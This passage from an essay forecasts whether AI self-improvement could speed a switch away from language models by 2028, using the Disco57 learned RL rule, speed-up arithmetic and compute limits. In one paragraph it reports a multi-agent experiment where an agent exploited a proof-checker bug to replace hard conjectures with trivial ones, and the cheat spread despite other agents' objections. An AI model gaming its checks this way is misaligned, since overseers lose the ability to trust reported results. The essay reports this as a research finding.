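2. A second network reads these outputs, together with the rewards, and produces targets for both the actions and the predictions.
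3. The agents adjust their networks towards the targets.
4. The program calculates how changes to the second network would have led the agents to earn more reward, and adjusts it accordingly.

The second network is the learning rule. By repeating the cycle, the program can discover what is worth predicting and how to use the predictions.

One version, Disco57, came from a search on 57 Atari games. When the team fixed the rule and used it to train new agents, it outperformed the leading human-designed rules on those games, including the one behind MuZero. It also beat published methods on ProcGen, a set of 16 games not used in the search. A rule discovered on a larger and more varied set of environments did even better on some unfamiliar tasks. The search for Disco57 used 1,024 processor cores for 64 hours. At full speed, the cores would have performed about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP, less than 0.5%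 of what Reflection AI used to pretrain Beam.

Here, AI improved reinforcement learning, the rival to prediction, with few resources. But people designed the search, choosing the games, the kinds of output and the form of the second network, and the agents didn't decide to improve themselves. The discovered rule also didn't lead to a better method of discovering rules, which the highest degree of self-improvement would require.

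Such a discovery would be hard to keep from developers of language models. Google DeepMind also develops the Gemini models, and a better rule for learning from reward might improve the RL stage of a hybrid, though the experiments covered games and didn't test this. If the rule worked equally well on pretrained models, it would help hybrids keep their lead. The separate learner would gain an advantage only if its methods worked poorly in networks already trained on text, or if it improved too quickly for anyone to copy it.

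A learner that can't read a paper is also poorly equipped to do AI research in general. If discovered rules keep failing to extend from games to broader tasks, that would be evidence against this path.

### How long a change of method would take

Suppose a change from language models to some other method would take ten years at the pace of human researchers. If all the work ran four times faster, it would take 2.5 years. But some experiments have to wait for compute, and faster thinking doesn't shorten a training run. If w is the share of the ten years spent waiting and AI does everything else s times faster, then:

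years needed = 10 × (w + (1 − w)/s)

| Share of time spent waiting | Other work 2 times faster | 4 times faster | 10 times faster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5.0 years | 2.5 years | 1.0 year |
| 25% | 6.3 years | 4.4 years | 3.3 years |
| 50% | 7.5 years | 6.3 years | 5.5 years |

Human researchers who started at the end of 2026 would finish at the end of 2036. With a fourfold speed-up they would finish in mid-2029, or in early 2033 if half of the original time were spent on waiting that could not be shortened. Self-improvement could therefore bring the change forward to before 2035 without making it possible by the end of 2028.

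METR's estimate of a twofold speedup measures research results, so it already includes time spent waiting. If the search for a new method sped up as much as Anthropic's ordinary research has, the ten-year change would take five years and finish at the end of 2031.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts allow for something faster. If research ran at twice the human pace until July 2027, and a superhuman AI researcher then raised it to ten times the human pace, the change would be complete around the middle of 2028, provided research never had to wait for experiments. If experiments made up half of the original time and ran no faster than before, the change would not be complete until 2032. The answer for the end of 2028 therefore depends heavily on whether research can proceed without long experiments.

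### Compute, measurement and investment

Compute is a bigger obstacle if a new method shows its advantage only at large scale. Testing 100 candidate methods with 10²² FLOP each would take 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a third of what Beam's pretraining took, but testing them with 10²⁵ FLOP each would take 10²⁷, more than ten times what most of the Claude models of 2026 took. Genewein and colleagues note that even purely digital researchers must wait for the results of larger and larger experiments. Better AI researchers could shorten the delay by choosing experiments more carefully but could not remove it, particularly if the learner had to practise on real robots.

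The search for a new method also requires a way to measure progress. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and Kinniment and colleagues warn that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. The usual measures favour the existing method. An automated researcher told to lower pretraining loss would always reject an agent that had never read any text, because it would predict text terribly. A researcher told to raise scores on an index of common benchmarks would reject it too. A developer could instead reward fast learning in unfamiliar games, but skill at games has been a poor guide to general ability.

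A measure that AI agents doing research can exploit would be worse than none. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of agents tried to prove increasingly difficult conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick quickly spread through the group. Some agents tried to report the cheating and eventually organised a boycott, but they could not stop it. Agents searching for better learning algorithms might likewise find one that exploits a flaw in the test without learning any better. The same problem could also slow improvements to language models, but their developers can at least compare test results with the experience of millions of users.

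Existing investment also favours language models. Companies have designed software, chips and products around them, and their AI researchers have read far more about transformers than about any alternative. Genewein and colleagues expect a paradigm shift to come mainly in response to the current approach reaching its limits. If self-improvement keeps language models advancing quickly, companies will have less reason to try other approaches.

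This argument is weaker if AI greatly increases how much research a company can do. Suppose a company puts 2% of its research effort into alternatives, and AI then multiplies its total effort by ten. At the same 2% share, the alternatives would get a fifth as much effort as the whole company had before. The company could also move its chips and staff to a new method once it had good evidence, much as OpenAI moved into large-scale RL on reasoning. Investment would therefore probably delay the search for a replacement more than the switch to one that clearly works.

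Together, these obstacles make it likely that AI will speed up improvements to language models more than it speeds up the search for a replacement. Language models would then be more likely to extend their lead, at least while the methods used to build them can still be improved.

### Why a lead can become larger and shorter

Faster research can widen the lead of language models and still bring it to an earlier end. Take an invented scale of general ability on which language models are 30 points ahead of the best agent trained without human text. At the human pace, language models gain 10 points a year and the agent gains 4. After ten years of research, someone finds a method that lets the agent jump ahead. Now suppose all research runs four times faster:

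| Date | Lead at the human pace | Lead with research four times faster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| End of 2026 | 30 points | 30 points |
| End of 2027 | 36 points | 54 points |
| End of 2028 | 42 points | 78 points |
| Mid-2029 | 45 points | 90 points, then the lead ends |
| End of 2036 | 90 points, then the lead ends | Already over |

With faster research, language models' lead at the end of 2028 is almost twice as large as it is at the human pace, but it lasts only six more months instead of eight more years.

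The lead could also reach a higher peak if AI sped up research on language models more than research on the rival agent. Suppose language models improved four times faster, but the rival agent's improvement and the search for its new method sped up only 1.5 times. Language models would then be about 257 points ahead when the search succeeded after 6.7 years, in 2033. If no better method existed, the lead would keep growing. Until the discovery, a chart of ability would look the same whether or not a better method existed, so a widening lead in 2028 would be poor evidence that language models will still be ahead in 2035.
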